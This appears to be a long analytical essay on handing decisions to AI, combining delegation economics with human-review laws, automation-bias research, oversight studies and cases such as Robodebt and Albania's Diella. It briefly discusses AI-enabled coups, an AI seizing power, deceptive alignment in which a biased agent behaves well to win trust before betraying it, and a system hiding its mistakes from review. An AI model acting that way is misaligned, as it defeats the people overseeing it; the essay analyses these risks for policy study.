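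Whether the AI's intellect matters here depends on what the AI contributes. If a leader uses AI soldiers because they never refuse an order, their obedience matters more than their intelligence, and a large number of fairly stupid machines might be enough. If he succeeds because an AI system found a weakness in the government's computers that no human expert could have, its intellect has changed who governs the country. But he chose the aim, so the power is his as long as the system obeys him.

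A commenter on *AI-enabled coups* argues that anyone attempting such a coup would have to trust the AI, because he couldn't easily use people to control it at the same time. That trust may be misplaced, since a misaligned system could seize power for itself. If the system stayed obedient, however, the coup would succeed without AI ever escaping human control. A rule that keeps AI systems firmly under human command therefore gives little protection against a coup by the people in command.

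## When it pays to let a better-informed agent decide

Anyone who commands an AI system still has to choose how much to leave to it. A minister may know that a system understands a problem far better than she does, but suspect that its aims differ slightly from hers. If she lets it decide, the decision will draw on its knowledge but serve its aims instead of hers. Economists studied this choice for decades before AI made it pressing, mostly with managers and financial advisers in mind. In their models, it is often better to let an agent with different aims decide, but a fairly small doubt about those aims can reverse the result.

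### A minister and her adviser

Suppose a minister must decide how much to spend on flood defences. As far as she knows, the right amount is equally likely to be anything from nothing to £1 billion. An AI system knows the right amount exactly, but it always wants to spend £100 million more, perhaps because its developers rewarded it for preventing floods but not for saving money. This gap is the *adviser's bias*, *b*, which is 0.1 in billions of pounds. The minister's loss is the square of her error, so a mistake of £200 million is four times as bad as one of £100 million.

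If she decides alone, she should spend £500 million, and her average loss is 1/12, or about 0.083. If she delegates, the AI always overspends by £100 million, and her loss is *b*², or 0.01.

She could also ask the AI for advice and then decide for herself, but she couldn't trust any exact figure it gave. If she believed its figures, it would report £400 million when the right amount was £300 million. Once she learned to subtract £100 million, it would add £200 million, and so on. Crawford and Sobel (1982) proved in *Strategic Information Transmission* that such an adviser reveals only which of several ranges contains the right amount.

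With a bias of 0.1, the AI can credibly report only whether the right amount is below or above £300 million. The minister then spends the midpoint of the reported range, either £150 million or £650 million. When the right amount is exactly £300 million, the AI would like to spend £400 million, which is halfway between those two sums, so it has no preference between them. It prefers the smaller sum when the right amount is below £300 million and the larger sum when the right amount is above it, so it has no reason to lie about the range.

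In general, the number of ranges *N* is the largest whole number for which

2*N*(*N* − 1)*b* < 1,

and the average loss from taking advice is

1/(12*N*²) + *b*²(*N*² − 1)/3.

The first term is what the minister would lose by knowing only the range if all the ranges were equally wide. The second is the extra loss from their unequal widths. The AI reports honestly only if the ranges get wider towards the top, and a wider range leaves her more to guess. With *b* = 0.1 there are two ranges and the loss is 0.031, about three times the loss from delegating.

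The table compares the options for other biases. Deciding alone costs 0.083 in every row.

| Bias | Taking advice | Delegating fully | Delegating with a spending ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.003 | 0.0001 | 0.0001 |
| 0.1 | 0.031 | 0.010 | 0.009 |
| 0.2 | 0.061 | 0.040 | 0.029 |
| 0.3 | 0.083 | 0.090 | 0.054 |

Ottaviani (2000) works through this example in *The Economics of Advice* and shows that full delegation beats advice whenever the adviser can credibly report anything. Once the bias reaches 0.25, the adviser can't, so the minister gains nothing by asking. Delegating is still better than deciding alone until the bias reaches about 0.29, where *b*² equals 1/12.

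*Authority and Communication in Organizations* (Dessein, 2002) shows more generally that delegating is better as long as the conflict of aims is not too large relative to the decision-maker's own uncertainty. A minister who already knew the right amount to within £200 million would lose only 0.003 by deciding alone, so she should make the decision herself, even though an uninformed minister should delegate it to the same AI.

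The last column shows the benefit of a limit. If the minister knows the bias, her best arrangement is to let the AI spend what it likes up to £1 billion minus the bias. For a bias of 0.3, the ceiling is £700 million, which changes delegation from slightly worse than deciding alone to clearly better. This supports Narayanan and Kapoor's view that institutions should control AI systems with limits of this kind.

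Their critics and allies who want a person to approve each proposal get less support from these models. Once the AI has chosen £400 million, the minister can work out that the right amount is £300 million, and she will want to cut the difference. If she can, the AI will add more in advance to offset the cut, and its choice becomes advice again. Delegation works better than advice in these models because she can't change the AI's decision. Dessein finds that keeping a veto also usually leaves the decision-maker worse off than delegating fully, unless the conflict is extreme. An agent that expects a veto has a reason to propose what the decision-maker will accept, even if the facts call for something else.

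### Honest advisers and trusting listeners

This argument assumes that the adviser distorts its advice when that benefits it. If developers could build an AI that always reported the right figure, regardless of how much it wanted to spend, the minister could act on the report and lose nothing, so advice would be better than delegation. *Strategic Communication with Lying Costs* describes a line of research in which agents can withhold information but can't lie. Whether that research or Sobel and Crawford's better describes AI advisers depends largely on how developers train them, so work on honesty could weaken the case for giving AI systems power.

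A second adviser may also help. In *Cheap Talk*, Wolitzky (2024) describes a decision-maker who acts on two advisers' reports if they agree and otherwise does something both would hate. Neither adviser then gains by lying if the other is honest. Wolitzky admits that such a punishment may not be realistic. Two AI systems with similar training might also agree on the same wrong answer.

A chatbot also advises many people at once, and some of them will take its advice literally. Suppose half the ministers do, and the AI can't tell which. In Ottaviani's model, it now recommends £200 million more than the right amount, instead of £100 million more. The sceptical ministers subtract the £200 million and learn the right amount. The trusting ones overspend by £200 million and lose 0.04, four times what they would have lost if everybody had been trusting. Teaching some people to discount an AI's advice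 could therefore hurt the rest, though Ottaviani suspects this would change if nobody could spend outside the original range.

### Trust and capability

The minister has known the AI's bias so far, which is generous. When the bias is uncertain, full delegation costs her the average of *b*², and squaring makes a rare large bias very expensive. Suppose the bias is almost always 0.1, but there is a probability *q* that training went wrong and the AI wants to spend £1 billion more than the right amount. Delegation then costs

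0.01 × (1 − *q*) + 1 × *q* = 0.01 + 0.99*q*.

This exceeds 1/12 when *q* exceeds about 7.4%. So a minister who is 92% sure that the AI nearly shares her aims should decide alone rather than hand over the whole decision, even though the AI knows the right answer and she is guessing.

More capability doesn't remove this limit. Ottaviani also considers an agent whose information is correct with probability *t* and is otherwise a random number, without the agent knowing which. The expected loss from delegating to it is (1 − *t*²)/12 plus the average of *b*². If the agent is informed half the time, the minister can tolerate a 1.1% chance of the large bias. If it is informed 90% of the time, she can tolerate 5.8%, and if it is always informed, 7.4%. Its knowledge can't improve beyond that, so she would never gain by fully delegating to an AI with a 10% chance of the large bias. She would do better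 with a system that was informed only half the time but certain to have a bias of 0.1, since its expected loss is 0.073, compared with 0.109 for a perfectly informed system with that 10% chance.

The 7.4% figure depends on letting the AI spend any sum, even £2 billion. If it can't exceed £1 billion, the minister can tolerate a chance of about 23% that it has the large bias. If it can't exceed £500 million, she needn't worry about the large bias at all, because the badly biased system would always spend £500 million, which is what she would have spent anyway. The mildly biased one would improve on her guess whenever the right amount was below £400 million. Someone who distrusts an AI will therefore often do better to limit its discretion than to give it none.

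This works because the minister knows that the AI tends to spend too much. If it might want to spend too little, she needs a floor as well. Ottaviani finds that when a bias of a known size is equally likely to go either way, asking for advice can work better than full delegation. The two possible biases cancel out on average, so the minister can take most recommendations at face value, and the AI gets what it wants without exaggerating. But she can set a ceiling or a floor only on something she can measure, such as spending, and not on how good an ambassador is.

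### Real authority without a formal grant

Many official decisions are a yes or a no, and for these the choice between advice and delegation may not matter. *Accept or Reject* presents a model in which an uninformed decision-maker gets the same outcome by taking advice as by delegating. Suppose an AI that likes lending recommends all the good loans and a few bad ones. As long as its recommendations are profitable on average, a banker who knows nothing else should approve them all. Deimen and Szalay reach a similar result in a different model, where the informed party gets its way regardless of who has the formal right to decide.

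Aghion and Tirole give a simple measure of how often this happens. An overseer learns enough to judge the options with probability *E*, and an agent does so with probability *e*. When the overseer is informed, she picks what she likes best. When only the agent is informed, she approves its proposal. The agent therefore has real authority in a share

(1 − *E*)*e*

of cases. If *E* is 0.2 and *e* is 0.9, that share is 72%. The overseer really decides in 20% of cases, and in the other 8% nobody knows enough to do anything. An AI system could thus control nearly three quarters of an office's decisions with no formal power at all.

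The AI's share of decisions rises as its overseer gets busier. If a large increase in proposals cut her chance of being informed from 0.2 to 0.05, the AI would control 86% of decisions even if it had not improved. *Exploring the Impact of Artificial Intelligence* (Gans, 2017) applies an older model to a person supervising a machine in many environments. Her judgement gets worse as the number of environments grows, and the machine ends up with real authority in some of them.

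The overseer is willing to sign only if the agent's proposals are better, on average, than doing nothing. If a few were disastrous enough, she would do better to reject every proposal she couldn't check. So she still has to trust the AI, but only enough to prefer its proposals to doing nothing.

Handing over the formal right as well would change little. It matters only when both sides are informed and disagree, and with these figures both are informed in 18% of cases. Suppose the agent's favourite option is worth 80% as much to the overseer, on average, as her own favourite. She gets 0.2 + 0.72 × 0.8 = 0.776 of the best possible payoff if she keeps the formal right, and 0.9 × 0.8 + 0.1 × 0.2 = 0.74 if she gives it away.

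Aghion and Tirole's main reason for giving away formal authority is that people work harder on decisions that nobody can overrule. If giving it away made the agent certain to find out what it needed, the overseer would get 0.8, compared with 0.776 from keeping it. But an AI system will read the files even if it can be overruled. This reason therefore applies much more to staff than to software, which suggests that institutions could keep the formal rights in human hands for a long time while AI systems made most of the decisions.

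Superiors may also fail to delegate, even when they are uninformed, because they enjoy making decisions. Dessein and Holden (2021) study this behavior and find that it is worst at the top of the hierarchy. If the finding is right, heads of government will be slower to hand over formal authority to AI systems than the heads of their tax offices.

### Why an organisation might want a weaker AI

*The Allocation of Decision Authority to Human and Artificial Intelligence* (Athey, Bryan and Gans, 2020) applies Aghion and Tirole's model to an AI working beside a human employee. In the paper's basic model, the AI's goals match the organisation's exactly but it doesn't always have the answer, while the employee has aims of his own and must make an effort to learn anything. The AI decides when it has the answer. Otherwise, the employee's proposal goes through.

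The employee's effort matters only when the AI fails. The more often the AI succeeds, the less reason he has to try, and Athey and colleagues compare him to a driver who falls asleep at the wheel. In their simplest example, an AI that is informed with probability *E* reduces the employee's own chance of being informed to 1 − *E*. If his favourite option is worth 80% of the organisation's favourite, the organisation gets

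*E* + 0.8 × (1 − *E*)².

With no AI, the organisation's payoff is 0.8. An AI that knows the answer half the time reduces this to 0.7, because the employee then also knows the answer only half the time. The organisation gains from the AI only if the AI is informed more than 75% of the time, and at 90% the payoff is 0.91. If the AI can't get above 50%, the organisation would do better with a worse AI or none at all.

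Athey and colleagues describe an "antagonistic" AI, which makes recommendations that employees dislike. The employees then work harder so that the organisation doesn't have to use the AI's choice.

The example exaggerates the problem. It assumes that without AI the employee always finds the answer, and few employees are that good. It also leaves out pay, though a firm could offer a bonus for catching the AI's mistakes. Athey drew much the same lesson, telling Stanford Graduate School of Business (2020) that organisations need to change how they motivate people when AI does part of their jobs. The model is still useful because it separates two reasons for giving an AI less power. The minister limits the AI's power because it may pursue the wrong goal, while this organisation does so because its staff would become inattentive. If the AI were good enough to replace the staff, the organisation's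 reason would no longer apply, but the minister's still would.

### What the models leave out

Most of these models treat a grant of authority as a single, permanent choice. In practice people can often take authority back, and Aghion and Tirole sketch how this would work. The agent starts a project without approval, and the overseer can stop it at a cost. If stopping costs £10 million, she will do it when she stands to gain £15 million but not when she stands to gain £5 million, so the agent keeps control of smaller matters. However, the cost of stopping may grow. A ministry that has dismissed the staff who used to do the work must hire and train replacements before it can switch the AI off, and as that cost rises, the AI gains control of larger matters.

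The agent's bias may also change. Aghion and Tirole hold fixed how well the agent's interests match the principal's, though they mention that an organisation could improve the match by choosing and training its staff, much as developers try to do with AI. Developers also update AI systems frequently. Suppose the minister is sure that the bias starts at 0.1, but each monthly update has a 1% chance of permanently raising it to 1. After eight updates, there is a 7.7% chance that the bias has changed, and full delegation is no longer worthwhile unless somebody has checked the system again.

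An agent can also conceal its bias. Li and Förster (2025), in *A dynamic model of authority in organizations*, find that some biased agents imitate less biased ones so that the decision-maker will keep them on. Surprisingly, they also find that the decision-maker generally benefits from the imitation. The behaviour is close to deceptive alignment, though their model isn't about AI.

In the flood example, each time the badly biased AI behaves as if its bias were 0.1, the minister loses 0.073 less than she would by deciding alone. When it finally spends £1 billion too much, she loses 0.917 more. Thirteen good decisions therefore outweigh one betrayal. But this holds only if the decisions are equally important, and organisations usually give trusted agents bigger ones. If the last decision matters 100 times as much as the others, the AI would have to behave well about 1,250 times first. This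 makes deceptive alignment a serious problem for institutions that extend trust in steps.

Officials don't bear the same losses as the public, so their decisions to delegate also depend on how much blame they expect. Suppose an official expects twice as much criticism for an AI's error as for an equally bad one of her own. She will delegate only if the AI's bias is below 0.20, instead of 0.29. If she expects half as much, as might a judge who can point to an algorithm's recommendation, she will delegate up to a bias of 0.41, even though the public is worse off once the bias exceeds 0.29. The models can therefore overestimate or underestimate how much power AI systems will get, even if every official is perfectly rational. Pressure from rivals would also push officials towards delegation, by increasing the losses from deciding slowly.

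Legitimacy is harder to add to the model, because the minister's loss depends only on the sum spent. It doesn't matter in the model whether she chose the sum, signed what an AI proposed, or let the AI spend the money itself. The people who live beside the river may care a great deal about who decides, since they can vote her out if the defences fail.

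## Whether human review leaves people in charge

Laws in the European Union and California require a person to take part in some decisions that a computer could make alone. But a clerk who approves whatever the computer recommends might satisfy these laws without deciding anything.

### Laws that require a person

Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, gives people the right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. Automatic refusal of an online loan application is one of the regulation's examples. The law allows such decisions if they are necessary for a contract, another law authorises them, or the person has explicitly consented. Even then, the person can ask for a human to intervene and can contest the outcome.

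A company can't necessarily get around the word "solely" by paying somebody to approve a computer's decisions. In a German case, a lender refused a loan to a woman known as OQ after the credit agency SCHUFA sent it negative information about her. SCHUFA told OQ her score but, citing trade secrecy, wouldn't disclose everything that went into it or how much each factor counted. It said that it only supplied information and that its partners made the decisions. The Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU) rejected this defence in *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), holding that calculating a score is itself an automated decision if a lender "draws strongly" on the result. The German court had found that banks almost always refused a loan when the score was too low.

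The CJEU wanted to close a gap in legal protection. If only the bank's refusal counted as a decision, OQ couldn't have demanded an explanation from SCHUFA, because officially it had made no decision. The bank couldn't have given her one either, because it didn't know how SCHUFA had calculated the score.

In effect, the court looked at real authority instead of formal authority. Verfassungsblog (2023) points out that the score counted as a decision because of a factual finding about the banks' behaviour. The same score might therefore count as a decision at one bank and as information at another. The court set no percentage, so the status of a score could be disputed if a bank followed low scores 70% of the time.

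The EU's AI Act deals more with what reviewers need for the job. The current text, in the European Commission's *Article 14*, requires companies to design high-risk AI systems so that people can oversee them effectively. Reviewers must be able to understand a system's limits, interpret its output, overrule it and stop it safely. They must also be able to stay aware of *automation bias*, the tendency to rely too much on what a computer produces. When a system identifies people remotely by their faces or other physical traits, two competent people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it, though the law can exempt police and border authorities.

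These duties don't apply yet. Under the postponed timetable in *Article 14*, they start on 2 December 2027 for the sensitive uses the Act lists, such as hiring, and on 2 August 2028 for AI in products that already have their own safety laws, such as medical devices.

A reviewer can know about automation bias and still be affected by it. Laux and Ruschemeier, in *Automation Bias in the AI Act*, also find that the Act divides responsibility for the problem unevenly between the companies that provide a system and the organisations that use it. This matters because a provider can display a warning, but the reviewer's employer decides how many cases she must review.

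Governor Gavin Newsom signed California's "No Robo Bosses Act" on 30 September 2026, and National Law Review's *California's 'No Robo Bosses Act'* reports that it takes effect on 1 July 2027. The law bars employers from relying solely on an automated system to discipline or dismiss someone. If they rely on one "primarily", a term the law doesn't define, a person must corroborate the result before they may use it. A broader bill, which Newsom vetoed in 2025, would have banned relying primarily on such systems and covered hiring and promotion too.

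National Law Review's *California Enacts Two New AI in Employment Bills* gives an example of how human review should work. An AI system checks timecards and reports that an employee is chronically absent. A reviewer reads the employee's file, sees that he was on protected leave, and stops the dismissal. But the law also lets the reviewer corroborate the result with the data the system used. A reviewer who looked only at the timecards would see the same absences and might repeat the mistake. The bill's author said that AI must remain "a tool controlled by humans", according to Sen. McNerney's office, but whether it does will depend a good deal on which records the reviewer checks.

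### Distrust and deference

Early experiments on algorithmic advice seemed to contradict each other. In *Algorithm Aversion* (2015), Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey asked people to bet on forecasts made either by a statistical model or by a person. People who had seen the model's forecasts and how they turned out were less willing to bet on it than people who hadn't, even when they had seen it beat the human forecaster. They seemed to forgive a person's mistakes more easily than a model's.

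Logg, Minson and Moore found nearly the opposite in *Algorithm Appreciation* (2019). They gave people the same numerical advice but labelled it as coming from either an algorithm or other people. Participants generally moved their estimates further towards the advice when they thought an algorithm had produced it. The preference weakened when they had to choose between the algorithm's estimate and their own. Experienced forecasters also relied on the algorithm less, which made them less accurate.

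The two findings can both be true. Dietvorst and his colleagues showed people an algorithm's errors, while Logg and her colleagues mostly asked people for a judgement before they had seen how the algorithm performed. A reviewer might therefore trust a new system too much until it makes an obvious mistake, and then too little. Expertise may also reduce trust, as it perhaps did with the restaurant inspectors.

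*When Combinations of Humans and AI Are Useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) combined the results of 106 experiments. On average, people working with AI did better than people alone, but worse than whichever of the two was better alone. The combination tended to improve on the better of the two when that was the person, and to do worse when it was the AI. For example, if a clerk judges 80% of loans correctly and an AI system judges 90% correctly, the two together might manage 85%. The clerk would make fewer mistakes with the system than without it, but the bank would make even fewer if it let the system decide alone.

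The experiments date from 2023 or earlier, so they don't show how people work with 2026 models. If the pattern holds, the case for using human review to improve accuracy weakens as AI gets better. Averages also hide differences between reviewers. One in ten of the bail judges, for example, made good decisions when they overruled the algorithm.

A clerk who wrongly overrules a good system makes a worse decision but is still in charge. People lose control when they stop checking, and some recent evidence suggests that they do. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users of its programming agent approve 97% of requests to run a command. It also reports that 1,053 paid testers caught only 13.6% of planted dangerous commands, and about 5% after 50 or more requests. The company published these figures to justify asking users for fewer approvals, and the testers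 had less at stake than people working on their own projects.

A high approval rate is, by itself, little evidence of how well people review an AI system's proposals. Suppose the system makes 100 proposals, three of which are bad. One clerk reads them all and rejects the bad ones, while another rejects three at random. Both approve 97%, but the second has about a 91% chance of approving all three bad proposals. An employer can tell the two clerks apart by planting proposals it knows to be bad and counting how many each clerk catches.

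The court's test in SCHUFA has the same problem. It measures how closely decisions follow the score, but banks that refuse almost everybody with a low score may be following it blindly, or they may have looked at each application and agreed. OQ would need an explanation of her score in either case.

### Users who give up the final say

Nobody has to follow a chatbot's advice about their private life, so users always have the final say. *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) examined how often they might be giving that up, using 1.5 million conversations with Anthropic's chatbot Claude from one week in December 2025. To protect users' privacy, a Claude model rated the conversations for *disempowerment potential*, the risk that a conversation would lead someone to form false beliefs, make value judgements that weren't really their own, or act against their values.

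Severe cases were rare, and the most common kind, a severe risk of false beliefs, appeared in 0.076% of conversations. At least a moderate risk of some kind appeared in about 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle, but in less than 1% of those about software. In one group of conversations, users repeatedly asked what to say to a romantic partner and appeared to send Claude's messages word for word. They could have edited the messages, but few seem to have changed much. Some users who sent messages Claude had drafted later regretted it, saying things like "it wasn't me".

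The study found signs that people had acted against their values in 18 of every 100,000 conversations. The true figure is probably higher, because somebody who regrets a message may never go back and tell the chatbot. Asking for advice and taking it is often sensible, though, and Sharma and colleagues don't count deference in itself as disempowerment.

Users gave a thumbs-up more often than usual to conversations with at least a moderate risk. Training a chatbot only to win approval might therefore make it more willing to decide for people. The share of conversations with at least a moderate risk also rose between late 2024 and late 2025 among those that received user feedback. The reason is unclear, since the kinds of people who give feedback may have changed.

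Anthropic employed some of the study's authors and supplied both the chatbot and the model that rated it. Sharma and colleagues compared the model's ratings with human ones and found that over 95% were within one level. This is a weak test because the scale has only four levels (none, mild, moderate and severe), so a model that rated everything "mild" would be within one level of every human rating except "severe". Still, the results are not favorable to Anthropic's product, so the company's interests are less likely to have shaped them.

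Users gave up the least control in software, where a program either runs or doesn't, and the most where the choice depended on what they valued. The same pattern may hold in government, where many decisions also depend on what people value, although government is very different from private life.

### A reviewer's day

Reviewers at work also have limited time for each case. Suppose an official must review 200 AI recommendations in an eight-hour day. If she takes no breaks, she has 2.4 minutes for each. In that time she has to open the file, understand the case, form her own view, compare it with the recommendation and record the result.

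If a proper check takes 12 minutes, checking all 200 would take 40 hours, so the office would need five officials instead of one. If the AI system then doubled its output, the office would need ten. A rule that required proper review of every case would limit AI to as much work as the available people could check. Managers who wanted to keep the savings from automation would be tempted to leave one official with all 200 files.

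Even if the official is conscientious and knows all about automation bias, she can seldom learn enough in 2.4 minutes to disagree. In Aghion and Tirole's terms, real authority then passes to whoever made the proposal. Article 14's power to overrule is of little use to her because she often doesn't know when to use it.

### How a review rule can protect a bad system

Ben Green, who studies governments' use of algorithms, argues that rules requiring human oversight can fail and also do harm. His paper *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2021) starts from evidence that people are bad at catching an algorithm's mistakes. Governments still present human oversight as a safeguard, which creates a false sense of security, so flawed systems get less scrutiny than they would without that assurance. The agency can then avoid responsibility when something goes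 wrong.

Suppose a ministry wants to buy a system that scores benefit claims for fraud. Members of parliament object that it makes too many mistakes. The minister promises that an official will review every score, and parliament approves the purchase. The official has 2.4 minutes for each case. When a newspaper reports that the ministry has stopped hundreds of honest people's benefits, the supplier says its scores were only advice, and the minister says a trained official approved each one. The official, who had the least power of the three, gets the blame. SCHUFA defended itself with a mild version of the supplier's argument.

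Green also argues that oversight can't answer the objection that an algorithm is inaccurate, unfair or inflexible. This is most convincing for faults that appear only across many cases. If a fraud score is slightly too harsh on everybody from one district, each decision may look reasonable to the official who reviews it, so somebody has to compare districts to find the fault. Green would require agencies to justify using an algorithm at all, show evidence that their proposed oversight works, and get public approval before they start.

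Green's claim that oversight rules make bad systems more acceptable depends on what would have happened without the rules. In the imagined case, parliament might have blocked the purchase, so the empty promise of oversight did damage. But an employer in California could already use software to help decide whom to dismiss, and needed nobody's approval to buy it. A weak duty to corroborate the software's result may not help the employee much, but the employer had little need for any legitimacy the duty provides. Green's argument is therefore stronger for public bodies that must win consent than for private firms that don't need it.

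Review also works better when the person affected can start it. The absent employee knows that he was on protected leave and has good reason to say so. An official with only a few appeals a day could spend an hour on each. People need to know that a computer was involved before they can appeal its decision, so California's written notice to dismissed and disciplined workers may be one of the more useful parts of its law. Appeals are unlikely to correct mistakes that benefit the person affected, such as a loan that should have been refused, because he has no reason to complain.

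### Control without reading every case

Supporters of looser oversight accept much of this criticism, but conclude that if nobody can check 200 cases properly, the official should check fewer cases and choose them better. The table compares three ways to spend her day. It assumes that ten of the 200 recommendations are wrong, that a 12-minute check finds every mistake, and that a 2.4-minute look finds one in ten.

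| How the official spends eight hours | Mistakes caught, on average |
|---|---|
| She looks at all 200 cases for 2.4 minutes each | 1 |
| She checks 40 cases at random for 12 minutes each | 2 |
| She checks the 30 cases about which the system is least sure, which contain six of the mistakes, and 10 of the others at random | 6.2 |

*Escalation*, or sending doubtful cases to a person, accounts for nearly all the benefit in the last row. The ten daily random checks catch a mistake only about once in four days, but they can reveal a rise in the error rate. Over a month of 20 working days, the official checks 200 cases the system was fairly confident about, and she should find about five mistakes. If an update tripled the error rate, she would find about 14 and could have the system switched off. Random sampling can also show the ministry that one district is faring worse than another, if it checks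 enough cases from each.

The plan still lets nearly four mistakes a day through. It also depends on the system's confidence being lower when it is wrong. If its confidence were unrelated to its mistakes, the 30 escalated cases would contain only one or two of them, and the official would catch no more than by choosing cases at random. A system that deliberately concealed its mistakes would be worse, because it would never escalate them.

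Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) gives some evidence that people adopt a similar approach without being told to. It studied Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, which by default asked users to approve each action. Users with fewer than 50 sessions let it run without any approvals in roughly 20% of sessions, and by about 750 sessions they did so in more than 40%. Yet experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in around 9% of turns (a turn is one stretch of work by the agent), compared with 5% for people who had used it about ten times. Anthropic concludes that experienced users had moved from approving each step to watching and intervening.

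The product started with approvals switched on, so part of the rise may just be users adjusting their settings. Experienced users may also take on harder projects that need more correction. An interruption doesn't show that the user would notice a dangerous action. Users most often interrupted to supply missing technical context or a correction (32%), and another 17% of interruptions came when Claude was slow, stuck or doing too much. The figures do show that many people who stopped approving every step were still watching, which is more than the planted-command test would lead one to expect.

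Agents can also refer decisions to people. Claude Code stopped to ask for clarification more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest, although Anthropic admits that it may not have stopped at the right moments. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* argues that developers can choose how much autonomy an agent has, whatever its capability. On this view, a developer could build an extremely capable agent that still has to ask before spending money.

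The reply is strongest for actions that people can undo. In a sample of nearly a million actions by agents using Anthropic's models, only 0.8% appeared irreversible. If the same were true of the official's 200 recommendations, only one or two a day would need approval in advance, and she could spend hours on each. She could correct the others after they took effect. Markets already work partly like this. After the Flash Crash of 2010, in which automated trading probably played a part, new rules introduced circuit breakers, according to the Knight First Amendment Institute essay. With these in place, nobody has to approve each trade.

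Anthropic uses its findings to argue that governments shouldn't require people to approve every action. It sells the agents that such a rule would slow down, and it used Claude to classify the actions. The 0.8% figure is hard to apply to other fields because nearly half the actions were in software engineering, where people can test code before using it and often restore the old version. Anthropic warns that checking an agent's work may take far more effort in law, medicine or finance.

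Reversing an official decision may also fail to undo its effects. If the ministry wrongly stops a woman's housing benefit, it can restore the payments as soon as someone finds the mistake, but if finding it takes three months, she may already have lost her home.

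## What civil governments have handed over

Governments gave computers power over people's benefits long before most people thought computers were intelligent. From 2015 to 2019, the Australian government ran a scheme, now known as Robodebt, to recover welfare payments it believed people had wrongly received. People on benefits reported their income every fortnight. A program took each person's annual income from tax records, spread it evenly over the fortnights, and compared the result with what the person had reported.

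Suppose a woman was out of work and on benefits for the first half of the year, then earned 2,000 dollars a fortnight for 13 fortnights. The Australian government's program would average her 26,000 dollars over all 26 fortnights and treat her as having earned 1,000 dollars in each, including those for which she had truthfully reported no income. It would then calculate that she owed money for every fortnight she had been on benefits. Unless she could find old payslips to disprove it, the debt stood. When the Federal Court of Australia approved a settlement in 2021, it found that the government had unlawfully claimed about A$1.76 billion from some 433,000 people.

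The Dutch tax authority used a more sophisticated model, which learned from past cases to score childcare benefit applications by risk. Amnesty International's *Xenophobic Machines* (2021) reports that lacking Dutch nationality raised an applicant's score. An official checked the highest-scoring applications but got no explanation of the scores. Parents who had made small mistakes could then be required to repay a whole year's benefit, often tens of thousands of euros. The scandal brought down the Dutch government in January 2021.

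Robodebt's formula set the debt itself, while the Dutch model only selected whom to investigate. Much of the damage in the Netherlands came from the harsh repayment rule, which officials and courts applied themselves, but the model helped determine which families faced that rule.

Neither system had much intellect. The government followed Robodebt's formula in a very large number of cases, and the formula made its decisions worse on average. Narayanan and Kapoor are right that governments have mostly used simple formulas to judge people. But these cases suggest that governments may give a simple formula power because it is cheap and the people it affects are poor, rather than because anyone has tested it carefully.

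### Diella's appointment

Albania did nearly the reverse in September 2025, when it gave an AI system a minister's title but little power. The system, Diella, began that January as a chatbot on e-Albania, the government's website for public services. Prime Minister Edi Rama announced that it would join his cabinet and take over public procurement, the government's purchases from private companies. Reuters' *Albania names AI bot as minister to oversee procurement, fight corruption* (2025) reported that Diella would manage and award all public tenders. Rama promised that this would make them "100-percent corruption-free" (Dawn, 2025).

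In the grades used here, Rama had announced both a delegated decision and an office, but the law provided for neither. When the president approved the 16-member cabinet on 15 September, Diella wasn't in it. DW's *Edi Rama wants you to trust Diella, Albania's AI minister* (2025) explains that the decree instead made Rama responsible for setting up and running the "virtual minister". Albania's constitution requires every cabinet member to be a natural person, meaning a human being.

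Three days later the government showed parliament a video in which the avatar asked lawmakers to judge it by its function. It said it was "not here to replace people, but to help them" (Fortune, 2025). Opposition members banged on their desks, and the speaker stopped the session after 25 minutes. Artan Fuga, a professor of communications, told DW that Rama had used the avatar as a distraction, so that the opposition debated Diella instead of the government's programme.

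Rama also described a much smaller role for Diella than he had announced. El País' *Albania, el laboratorio de Europa* quotes him as saying that the government was not delegating final decisions to it, only the fast processing of data. Andi Hoxhaj, a legal scholar at King's College London, told the newspaper that its purpose was to spot irregularities among bidders and check whether they qualify. An official could ignore any irregularity it flagged.

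### The investigation of Diella's builders

In December 2025, Albania's special anti-corruption prosecutors took action against the National Agency for the Information Society (AKSHI), which built and runs Diella. Tirana Times' *AKSHI Director Arrested in Major Corruption Probe* (2025) reports that the operation led to measures against eight people, including the agency's director general and her deputy. El País reports that both women were under house arrest.

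Prosecutors accuse senior officials at the agency of rigging tenders for a criminal group in return for kickbacks. They also suspect that a technology entrepreneur was kidnapped and threatened with death to make him drop appeals against more than a dozen of the agency's tenders. According to IntelliNews' *Agency behind Albania's AI minister faces corruption investigation* (2026), the investigation was still open as of August 2026 and none of the accused had been indicted. Diella's development wasn't among the tenders in question.

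The allegations, if true, show how little an AI system that only scored bids could do about this kind of corruption. The avatar told parliament that it had no relatives to favour and no friends to reward with contracts, but even an impartial system can't consider an appeal that a frightened man has withdrawn. It also can't do much about a rigged specification. If a ministry asks for a supplier with ten years' experience of serving that ministry, only one firm may qualify, and the system will have to choose it.

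Jorida Tabaku, an opposition member of parliament, raised a different objection, warning in El País that AI in a system without integrity could become a black box that centralises power. Rigging many tenders used to require corrupting many officials. If one program awarded them all, controlling that program would be enough, and the decree put it under the prime minister. This is a small civilian version of the worry about AI systems with secret loyalties.

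### What Diella decides now

A year after the announcement, Diella still wasn't awarding tenders. In September 2026 the economy minister, Delina Ibrahimaj, said the aim was to bring AI into procurement by autumn 2027, according to the Media and Information Agency's *Inteligjenca artificiale në prokurimet publike*, a government release. On 10 November, Rama told a forum in Paris that he very much hoped AI would carry out the entire procurement process, as Tv Klan's *Rama optimist* (2026) reports.

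Later that month the government presented a new model in which a central body will handle purchases for the ministries. The government's own account, the Media and Information Agency's *Modeli i ri i Prokurimit të Përqendruar*, says that AI will support every stage but humans will still make the decisions. Rama said work on the new electronic system was only now ready to start. He expects the system to draw on more than 40 public registers, so that firms no longer have to collect certificates before they bid. Albeu's *Rama on the new procurement model* lists the AI's tasks as analysing risk and preparing documents.

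Rama's two November statements may be compatible. An AI system could write the specification, check the bidders and rank the offers, and an official could then sign the result. In that case, the official would control the decision only to the extent that they were likely to catch the system's mistakes.

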